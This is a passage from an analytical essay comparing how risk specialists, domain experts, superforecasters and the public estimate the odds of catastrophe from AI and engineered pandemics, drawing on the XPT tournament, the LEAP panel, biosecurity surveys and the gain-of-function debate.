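People who start with different probabilities don't necessarily converge when they see the same evidence, even if they agree about what it means. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours catastrophe. Suppose specialists start at 20% and authors at 5%, and both groups think the evidence doubles the odds. The specialists move to 33% and the authors to 9.5%. The gap between them grows from 15 to 24 percentage points but stays the same in log-odds.

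Self-selection would therefore produce a stable gap if the groups differed from the start and interpreted later events in the same way. But the stable gap is only weak support for self-selection, because ChatGPT was mainly evidence about capabilities. A large part of the disagreement is probably about whether people could control much more capable systems, and ChatGPT did little to settle that.

If private information explains a gap between two groups' estimates, the gap should narrow once that information becomes public. After 2022, the authors' HLMI dates moved a long way towards the early dates that specialists tend to give. At the 2026 summit, half of the respondents expected an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, although by an easier definition than HLMI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that AI experts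 underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. So people close to the technology may well have known or understood something about its pace that others didn't. But the authors' risk estimates moved much less than their dates, so this advantage probably explains little of the gap in risk.

If exposure to arguments about AI risk raises estimates, the authors' estimates should also have risen after ChatGPT, when those arguments received far more public attention. Two years later their mean had risen by only about two percentage points from its 2023 level, which already reflected nearly a year of the debate. Casual exposure therefore seems to have had a small effect, unless less worried newcomers lowered the mean and masked a larger one. But reading news stories about the danger is very different from studying it for years,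 so the small rise doesn't rule out an effect of specialist work. Comparing authors across editions who reported giving the subject the same amount of thought would show whether opinion moved mainly among those who had studied it or across the whole field.

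## When both groups answer the same questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 169 people the same questions about threats to humanity and offered them money for persuading one another. This Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) avoids the differences in wording and date that complicate comparisons between separate surveys of AI researchers. But many of its "domain experts" already had ties to the existential-risk community, so the results are better evidence of how experts differ from skilled generalists than of how risk specialists differ from their wider fields.

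### Who the experts were

The generalists were 89 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. To find experts, the organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history. The institute chose 80. It classed 32 as experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and the other 15 as "general" experts, who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole.

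The 15 general experts were risk specialists in the sense used here, but so were many of the 65 domain experts. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Even if that 44% included all 15 general experts, the rest must have been about 20 domain experts, or 31% of that group. By comparison, AI Impacts estimated that safety researchers made up at most 10.3% of its 2023 respondents.

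The biology group was especially unlike its field. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 14 people in the group, eight of them graduate students, and warns against treating them as a representative sample. The organisers said they would expect the group to be more concerned about catastrophe than attendees of a global health security conference.

Taking part was also a more unusual choice for experts than for superforecasters, who were used to such tournaments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months on the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept arguments for extinction risk. The commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The dropout rates alone don't show that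 the experts who joined had unusual opinions, but personality tests could have checked the commenter's idea.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams that wrote shared summaries of the arguments for high and low estimates. Experts and superforecasters exchanged views only later. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

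Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Each participant gave their own estimate and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people who predicted those answers best scored highest. The method assumes that someone who understands how other careful forecasters think is probably a careful forecaster too.

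People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The five domain experts on AI in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But the method may favour people with typical opinions. If everyone assumes that others think much as they do, the people nearest the middle will score best even if the whole group is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar also point out that superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts together. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' views.

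### What each group predicted

In the table, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The figures are medians. They come from about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and only seven biology experts, plus 14 or 15 general experts who answered the nuclear questions.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | General existential-risk experts | Superforecasters |
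|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | – | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | – | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | – | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | – | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 7.24% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.7% | 0.074% |

The organisers give no separate figures for the general experts in their accounts of the AI and pathogen results. Climate change is missing because the organisers did not list it among the catastrophe forecasts, although participants made forecasts about warming and green technology.

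Only the nuclear rows, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compare general risk specialists with people who work on the threat itself. The general specialists' median was slightly lower than the nuclear experts' for catastrophe and slightly higher for extinction. With so few people in each group, neither difference means much, and the survey could easily have missed a real twofold or threefold difference in odds. The nuclear experts may also have included people who took up the subject because they feared extinction. Experts from other fields gave the same 8% for nuclear catastrophe but only 0.19% for nuclear extinction.

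Domain experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters in every row, but the reasons differed by risk. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. For AI this is 25% among the domain experts and 18% among the superforecasters, so they disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For engineered pathogens it is 33% among the domain experts and about 1% among the superforecasters, and for nuclear weapons it is 7% and 2%. For these two risks, much of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. In the nuclear case, the institute suspects that the two groups had different views of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

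The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% that machine learning authors gave in August 2022 for an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence, even though the experts had closer ties to the risk community. The tournament's question was narrower because it had a 2100 deadline and didn't count a future in which people survive but aren't in control. Scott Alexander thought all the estimates were low, as he wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. He had put extinction from AI alone at 33%, while the tournament's experts put extinction from any cause at 6% and catastrophe from any cause at 20%.

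Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Private knowledge of AI models wouldn't explain higher estimates for nuclear war, so the pattern counts against private information as the main source of disagreement. A general readiness to expect disaster or arguments that apply to many threats at once would explain it. Some participants may also have thought that AI would make pandemics or wars more likely.

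The groups agreed more about which risks to prioritise than about how likely those risks were. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

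### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant dates, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

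Worried people might also give extreme forecasts only for the long run because they expect the danger to come late. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The overestimates of other people's forecasts fit Karger and colleagues' explanation better, although people of every opinion commonly project their own views onto others.

Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and nobody had to post in the discussions. Another said that a single early forecast had taken about 90 minutes, that replies often took more than a week, and that most of the dozen team-mates had anonymous usernames. A third wanted live calls instead of comment threads. These complaints make the tournament a weaker test of whether studying the arguments changes estimates.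 Many experts had also settled their views before they arrived.

Estimates for pathogens did change, although participants had not debated them. The organisers feared that discussion might produce ideas useful to an attacker, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by a factor of about ten, while the biology experts' median rose slightly. Only seven of the 14 biology experts answered the second survey, so their median could have risen because of who dropped out.

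Disagreement over when powerful AI will arrive accounts for only a small part of the gap on AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' odds were about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and about six times with it. The unconditional medians are lower than those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.

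The two sides agree more about the very long run. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. Much of the disagreement about this century may therefore be about how quickly things could go wrong, though the thousand-year question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction.

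### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

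The two groups tied overall, but which one did better depended on the field. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures. The first three are written tests for language models, and the last is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

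| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results favours the AI experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour the AI experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably have the same explanation, that language models improved faster than expected, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single result.

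The climate experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their accuracy there may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field.

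Accuracy in short-term forecasting had almost no relationship with estimates of long-term risk, including the risk of extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. Many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A person who expects things to carry on as usual will do well on such questions every year until a catastrophe. And someone good at predicting test scores may have no special insight into whether people could control a superintelligence.

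The direct test, whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, is even less informative. AI experts put the chance at 0.35% and superforecasters at 0.01%. If no such catastrophe occurs, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003 to 1.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute describes the panel's members as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and a sample of the public. Because the experts were chosen for prominence in several professions, they differ as a group from both risk specialists and a random sample of machine learning authors.

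*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the panel's answers to questions about harm from AI, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A train crash caused by AI could meet the threshold if it killed 50 people, so these figures show little about how likely the panel thinks extinction is.

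The institute asked for estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who held both of these views, gave the second scenario a 25% chance and applied the 2% estimate to every other future would put the overall chance at 4%.

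The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for nearly the same outcome, with no assumption about progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower estimate in 2026, even when told to assume very rapid progress. A general fall in concern is unlikely to explain the difference, because AI had advanced faster than expected in the meantime. It is more likely that the estimates differ because many of the tournament's experts were recruited through existential-risk circles, although the wording of the questions also differed slightly. A breakdown by profession would help to test this, but the summary combines computer scientists, economists and policy researchers into one expert median.

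The 2026 summit's median of 25% included causes other than AI, but the panel's answers allow a rough adjustment before comparing it with the machine learning authors' 10%. If progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Applying that share to the summit's median gives about 17%, which is still well above 10%. AI's share is probably higher for the summit question, because that question included disempowerment, which AI is much more likely to cause than a pandemic is.

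Repeated surveys also show how people change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. They used a ten-level scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The groups moved closer on AI's impact after nine months of news about it, although four months of argument in 2022 had barely changed their views of risk.

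By 2026 the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts about AI progress. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2028, two years earlier than the experts predicted. So generalist forecasters aren't permanently sceptical about AI. Their earlier scepticism may have been a reasonable response to the evidence available in 2022, or a mistake they have since corrected.

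### Whether such probabilities are worth having

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that none of these estimates should guide governments. They think quoting a probability of doom serves mainly to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They reissued the essay more than two years after first publishing it because they thought newer estimates were no more rigorous.

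Narayanan and Kapoor look for a method that could justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable record. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and past industrial accidents are poor substitutes, because none shows whether people can build a superintelligence or control one. A theory can sometimes replace a record, as when astronomers use physics to estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, but no theory of AI and society is nearly as reliable. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for policies that impose heavy burdens, such as restricting the release of open AI models, because governments owe the people who bear those burdens an explanation they could reasonably accept.

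They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, and the essay accepts that estimates of extinction risk may be useful to researchers and companies.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Karger has defended collecting the numbers, arguing that disagreements in such a complicated field are much harder to discuss without them. A person who says AI is "a serious risk" might mean 0.4% or 40%, and an opponent can't tell which claim to answer. The institute also hopes to validate its methods gradually. The tournament included questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, so researchers can eventually check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight or 28.

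Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated a method for estimating the risk of extinction, and the near-zero correlations in the tournament's follow-up support them. But their objection applies equally to low estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% is no better founded than the experts' 3%, and a government that did nothing because it thought the danger negligible would also be relying on an unvalidated judgement. The groups still differ in what they believe, and researchers don't need to know the true probability to investigate whether those beliefs came from self-selection, study or private information.

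## Engineered pandemics: biosecurity specialists, virologists and public health researchers

Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of virologists, microbiologists or epidemiologists how likely an engineered pandemic is to cause human extinction. Risk specialists have put the chance at up to about 3% over a century. The closest surveys of the wider field asked about much smaller outbreaks, the origin of COVID-19 or general levels of concern, so the gap between specialists and the wider field can't be expressed as a ratio, as it can for AI. Judging by the available numbers, people seem to disagree less about how often humans will cause an epidemic than about whether one could kill everybody.

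An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have altered or built, whether it escapes from a laboratory or someone releases it on purpose. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search that found only three surveys of expert concern about this threat. The post's author thinks only one of them was well designed, and that one had 13 respondents. The lack of data matters because the funder Coefficient Giving has made more than $290 million in biosecurity grants and is particularly interested in engineered pandemics.

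### What risk specialists have estimated

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. In the 2008 Oxford conference poll, the median estimates for extinction before 2100 were 2% from engineered pandemics and 0.05% from natural ones.

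Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the 2008 poll but considered its answers subjective and probably unreliable. They added two calculations of their own, one of which starts from laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States:

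annual chance of a pandemic = (0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8%.

Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe:

annual chance of existential catastrophe = (0.016% to 0.8%) × 1/10,000 = 0.0000016% to 0.00008%.

Over a century this comes to between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 12,500.

The other calculation extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this pattern to attacks that kill five billion people, assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 0.014% per century for terrorism, and a similar method gives 0.005% for biological warfare.

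| Estimate | Outcome | Chance over about a century |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% |
| Oxford conference poll, 2008 | Extinction | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from past attacks and wars | Extinction | 0.005% to 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from research accidents and misuse | Existential catastrophe | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

Ord's figure is more than 400 times the highest result of the accident calculation, so risk specialists disagree with one another far more about pandemics than about AI. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant their calculations to be conservative. Their historical data leaves out the spread of cheaper and easier biotechnology, which they regard as the main source of future risk. The result depends most on the 1-in-10,000 assumption, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". With the highest pandemic rate, changing that assumption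 to about 1 in 24 would produce Ord's figure.

### Surveys closer to the wider field

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used a modified Delphi study to ask American experts how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security. Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a presentation to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, explains that such assessments often rely on expert opinion because there are few historical examples and little intelligence. The experts' opinions differed widely, even about attacks far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

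The best sample of working scientists comes from a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. John Halstead, a political philosopher making a documentary about the origin of COVID-19, proposed the survey, according to Medical Brief. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. The respondents were 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 others, mainly in biosafety and evolutionary genetics. To protect them from political pressure, the researchers kept the survey anonymous and left out countries rated "not free", including China and Russia.

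On average, respondents gave a 77% chance that COVID-19 had jumped naturally from animals to people and a 21% chance that it had come from a research-related accident. Virologists gave the natural explanation 82% and epidemiologists 72%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. About one in five experts thought a natural origin was no more likely than the alternatives. Generalists answered the same question similarly in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), where ten of 54 superforecasters thought an accident was the most likely cause.

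The disciplines differed more about the future, with 96% of virologists and 85% of epidemiologists expecting the next pandemic to come from nature. Three virologists and 12 epidemiologists chose something else, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% or 3% of the time. Virologists may understand laboratory safety better, or they may be reluctant to suspect their own field. The answers are also weak evidence of what either group thinks about extinction, because a scientist can be sure that the next pandemic will be natural and still think that the worst one this century will be engineered.

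In *Specialist Opinion*, the virologist Wain-Hobson points out that 33% of respondents claimed to be familiar with a non-existent paper that Ackerman's team had included in a list of studies about the origin of COVID-19. Another 11% knew none of the studies. Wain-Hobson calls the findings devastating, but they matter less for learning what the field believes than for learning where the virus came from. Respondents who knew more of the literature gave much the same probabilities as those who knew less.

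In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

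The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 people who weren't a broad sample of the field. They included attendees of AI-biosecurity workshops, staff of biosecurity think tanks and heads of molecular biology laboratories. About 83% had expertise in biosecurity, and only eight were laboratory biologists without it. The organisers had approached about 1,500 people and warned them that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours, so the 3% who finished it must have been unusually interested in the subject.

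Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030. The organisers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already had. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate should have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. But when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader outcome that included very costly outbreaks with fewer deaths. The two groups were different, so nobody had necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that people's forecasts of the risk if AI gained an ability are a poor guide to what they will believe once AI has it.

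The newest and smallest survey, reported in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (Sabra, Friess and colleagues, 2026), had 13 participants out of 25 experienced biosecurity experts invited. They were considerably worried about engineered pathogens but slightly more worried about natural ones. Ord estimated that an existential catastrophe was more than 300 times as likely to come from engineered pandemics as from natural ones. The experts could agree with that estimate and still worry more about natural disease, because it causes far more outbreaks.

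### How often, and how bad

A constant annual risk of 0.3% would add up to about 26% over a century. For Ord's 1 in 30 to be right as well, about one in eight of these epidemics would have to end in an existential catastrophe. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption, the share would be at most one in 10,000. The biosecurity experts' 0.3% is compatible with either view of the chance of an existential catastrophe.

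The same is true of estimates for attacks by individuals. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if it gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan an attack. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If even one such epidemic in 6,000 killed everyone on Earth, those cases alone would bring the average to about 1.4 million. So unless the worst cases were deliberately left out of the calculation, the estimate implies that an attack would very rarely cause extinction, even though the paper presents such attacks as a serious danger.

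In the 2022 forecasting tournament, too, biology experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen (experts said 1%, superforecasters 0.01%) than about the chance of a catastrophe from one.

### Why the disciplines see different dangers

A virologist is well placed to judge whether one pathogen could spread everywhere and kill nearly everyone it infects. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that virulence and transmission often trade off, so evolution tends not to produce the worst combination. No existing disease, they agree, has the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach all at once. But they argue that each of these traits exists in some disease, and that biotechnology might combine them. A scientist who knows how hard it is to change one trait without weakening another has good reason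 to think such a combination unlikely.

Biosecurity specialists study who might attempt a biological attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list at least one active state biological weapons programme in almost every year from 1915 to 1994, and 18 known or possible uses of such weapons between 1915 and 2000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction. This history shows that some people want to cause mass death, but not that they could cause a global catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say non-state groups have so far lacked the ability.

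Some arms-control specialists are sceptical for political and practical reasons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, argues that the anthrax letters of 2001 were poor evidence of what terrorists could do, because the anthrax appeared to have come from an American biodefence laboratory with far better facilities. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, many official threat assessments concentrate on narrow technical details and neglect social factors, and the intelligence analysts responsible for them have almost no contact with social scientists.

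Forecasts of a 2025 trial suggest that virologists are the least doubtful of three groups surveyed about what amateurs could achieve in a laboratory. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, with or without help from AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, before the results came out, to predict what share of the novices would finish all three main tasks.

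| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences could be due to chance. But if they are real, virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. A virologist who gives a low extinction estimate would then be more likely to base it on what a pathogen can do than on what an amateur can do.

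The trial also shows how much new evidence changed estimates of risk. At the start, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed greatly. Forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so some may simply have moved towards the group. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much later ones would help a novice.

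### The gain-of-function dispute

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, sometimes including greater transmissibility or lethality, usually to learn how natural strains might become dangerous. Experiments on H5N1 bird flu in the early 2010s led to a long dispute over whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident. Both sides calculate that risk by multiplying the chance that an accident starts a pandemic by the number of people the pandemic would kill.

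The figures that Millett and Snyder-Beattie collected vary widely. The table combines the lowest and highest of them for research in the United States.

| | Lowest figures | Highest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance that an accident starts a pandemic | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 4 million | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths per year | 80 | 1,000,000 |

The two accident rates and the lower death toll come from Gryphon, and that death toll is for an escaped natural flu virus. The higher death toll, a billion, comes from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who called for a moratorium on creating new pathogens of this kind. The accident rates differ by a factor of 50 and the death tolls by a factor of 250, so the expected deaths differ by a factor of 12,500. A regulator could reasonably tolerate 80 expected deaths a year from a useful research programme, but almost no research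 would justify a million.

Much of the argument over accident rates is about which laboratories to count. Critics tend to start from the general record of high-security laboratories, including those with ordinary lapses. Defenders argue that the few teams that do this work take extra precautions, so the general record overstates their risk. That can be true of an excellent laboratory, but its own record is too short to show that it has an accident once in a thousand years rather than once in a hundred.

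The dispute also divides virologists. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, is a persistent critic of the research. In the 2024 survey, 18 of the 83 experts who added general comments wanted stricter controls on dangerous pathogens, while 10 warned that excessive rules would hold back research. Self-interest could bias both virologists, whose careers depend on permission to experiment, and biosecurity specialists, whose careers depend on the danger being real. Think Global Health reports that in May 2025 an American executive order paused high-risk gain-of-function research in the United States and suspended federal funding for it abroad.

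### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord gave far too little evidence for his estimates. Ord mainly worries that biotechnology is becoming available to many more people. In an interview that Thorstad quotes, Ord said this could make the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" thousands or millions of times larger. Thorstad accepts that weak governance could increase the risk, but points out that this doesn't support any specific probability. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe needs much stronger evidence than a list of worrying trends.

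He applies the same standard to natural pandemics. He argues that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times, so Ord needs to explain what sort of pandemic would be worse. One reply is that the right comparison is 10,000 varied natural pandemics, some much deadlier than COVID-19, which killed well under 5% of the people it infected. This corrects the comparison, but it doesn't show that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right.

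Critics also replied that Ord's outcome includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so arguing that some people would survive is not enough to refute him. This reply helps Ord most if recovery would be very difficult. In the discussion below *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the post's author thinks it would not be and puts existential risk from biology at about one in ten million, reasoning that almost any disease would leave enough people to rebuild. Others answered that the survivors might lack the easily mined fuels and minerals that made industrial civilisation possible the first time.

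Thorstad has less support for his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. A reader objected that an earlier part of his series had supported a similar claim with only three sources: a group of health researchers at King's College, an expert panel convened by one of them, and another research team. Without a survey of the wider field, nobody knows what most experts think. Thorstad's best argument doesn't depend on their views. Ord's figure is a personal judgement, and the published evidence for it is too thin to convince a sceptic that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 30.

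### When the reasons have to stay secret

A biosecurity specialist may have good reasons for a high estimate but refuse to publish them, because a convincing account of how to cause a catastrophe could help someone do it. AI companies' secrets tend to come out within months, but specialists hope the most dangerous biological details never will. So no one can test whether disclosure would close the gap in estimates.

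Secrecy has made the existing numbers less useful. Participants in the 2022 tournament never debated extinction from pathogens, so outsiders know that biology experts gave 1% but not what they were imagining. Some people would rather not estimate the risk carefully at all, because publicising a high figure might attract attackers. Others reply that politicians and newspapers already discuss bioterrorism openly, so another number would add little danger.

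Keeping arguments private can bias the public debate in either direction. If the strongest reasons for alarm stay private while sceptics publish freely, outsiders will underestimate the risk. But outsiders also can't correct mistakes in arguments they haven't seen, and the small group that shares those arguments may become overconfident.

An outsider who knows only that a specialist has a secret reason for concern should usually change their estimate very little. Suppose specialists would claim to have such a reason 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because they might sincerely believe a bad argument. The claim is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it raises an estimate of 1% to about 1.5%.

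Independent reviewers could make a secret argument more persuasive. For example, a scientific academy could choose virologists who doubted the risk, show them the argument under strict confidentiality, and publish their estimates from before and after. If the panel would endorse a sound argument 50% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, its endorsement would multiply the odds of the danger by 10, raising an estimate of 1% to about 9%. Panels would also have to report when they were not persuaded, or the specialists could keep trying new reviewers until some agreed.

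Much of the disagreement doesn't involve dangerous details, such as how to carry out an attack. A survey could ask virologists how often laboratory workers become infected, how likely an outbreak is to escape control, and what share of humanity the worst plausible pandemic would kill. Commenters on the forum post similarly proposed asking about individual steps instead of overall fear. The answers would show which step accounts for the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 12,500.

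## Nuclear war: existential-risk researchers and nuclear specialists

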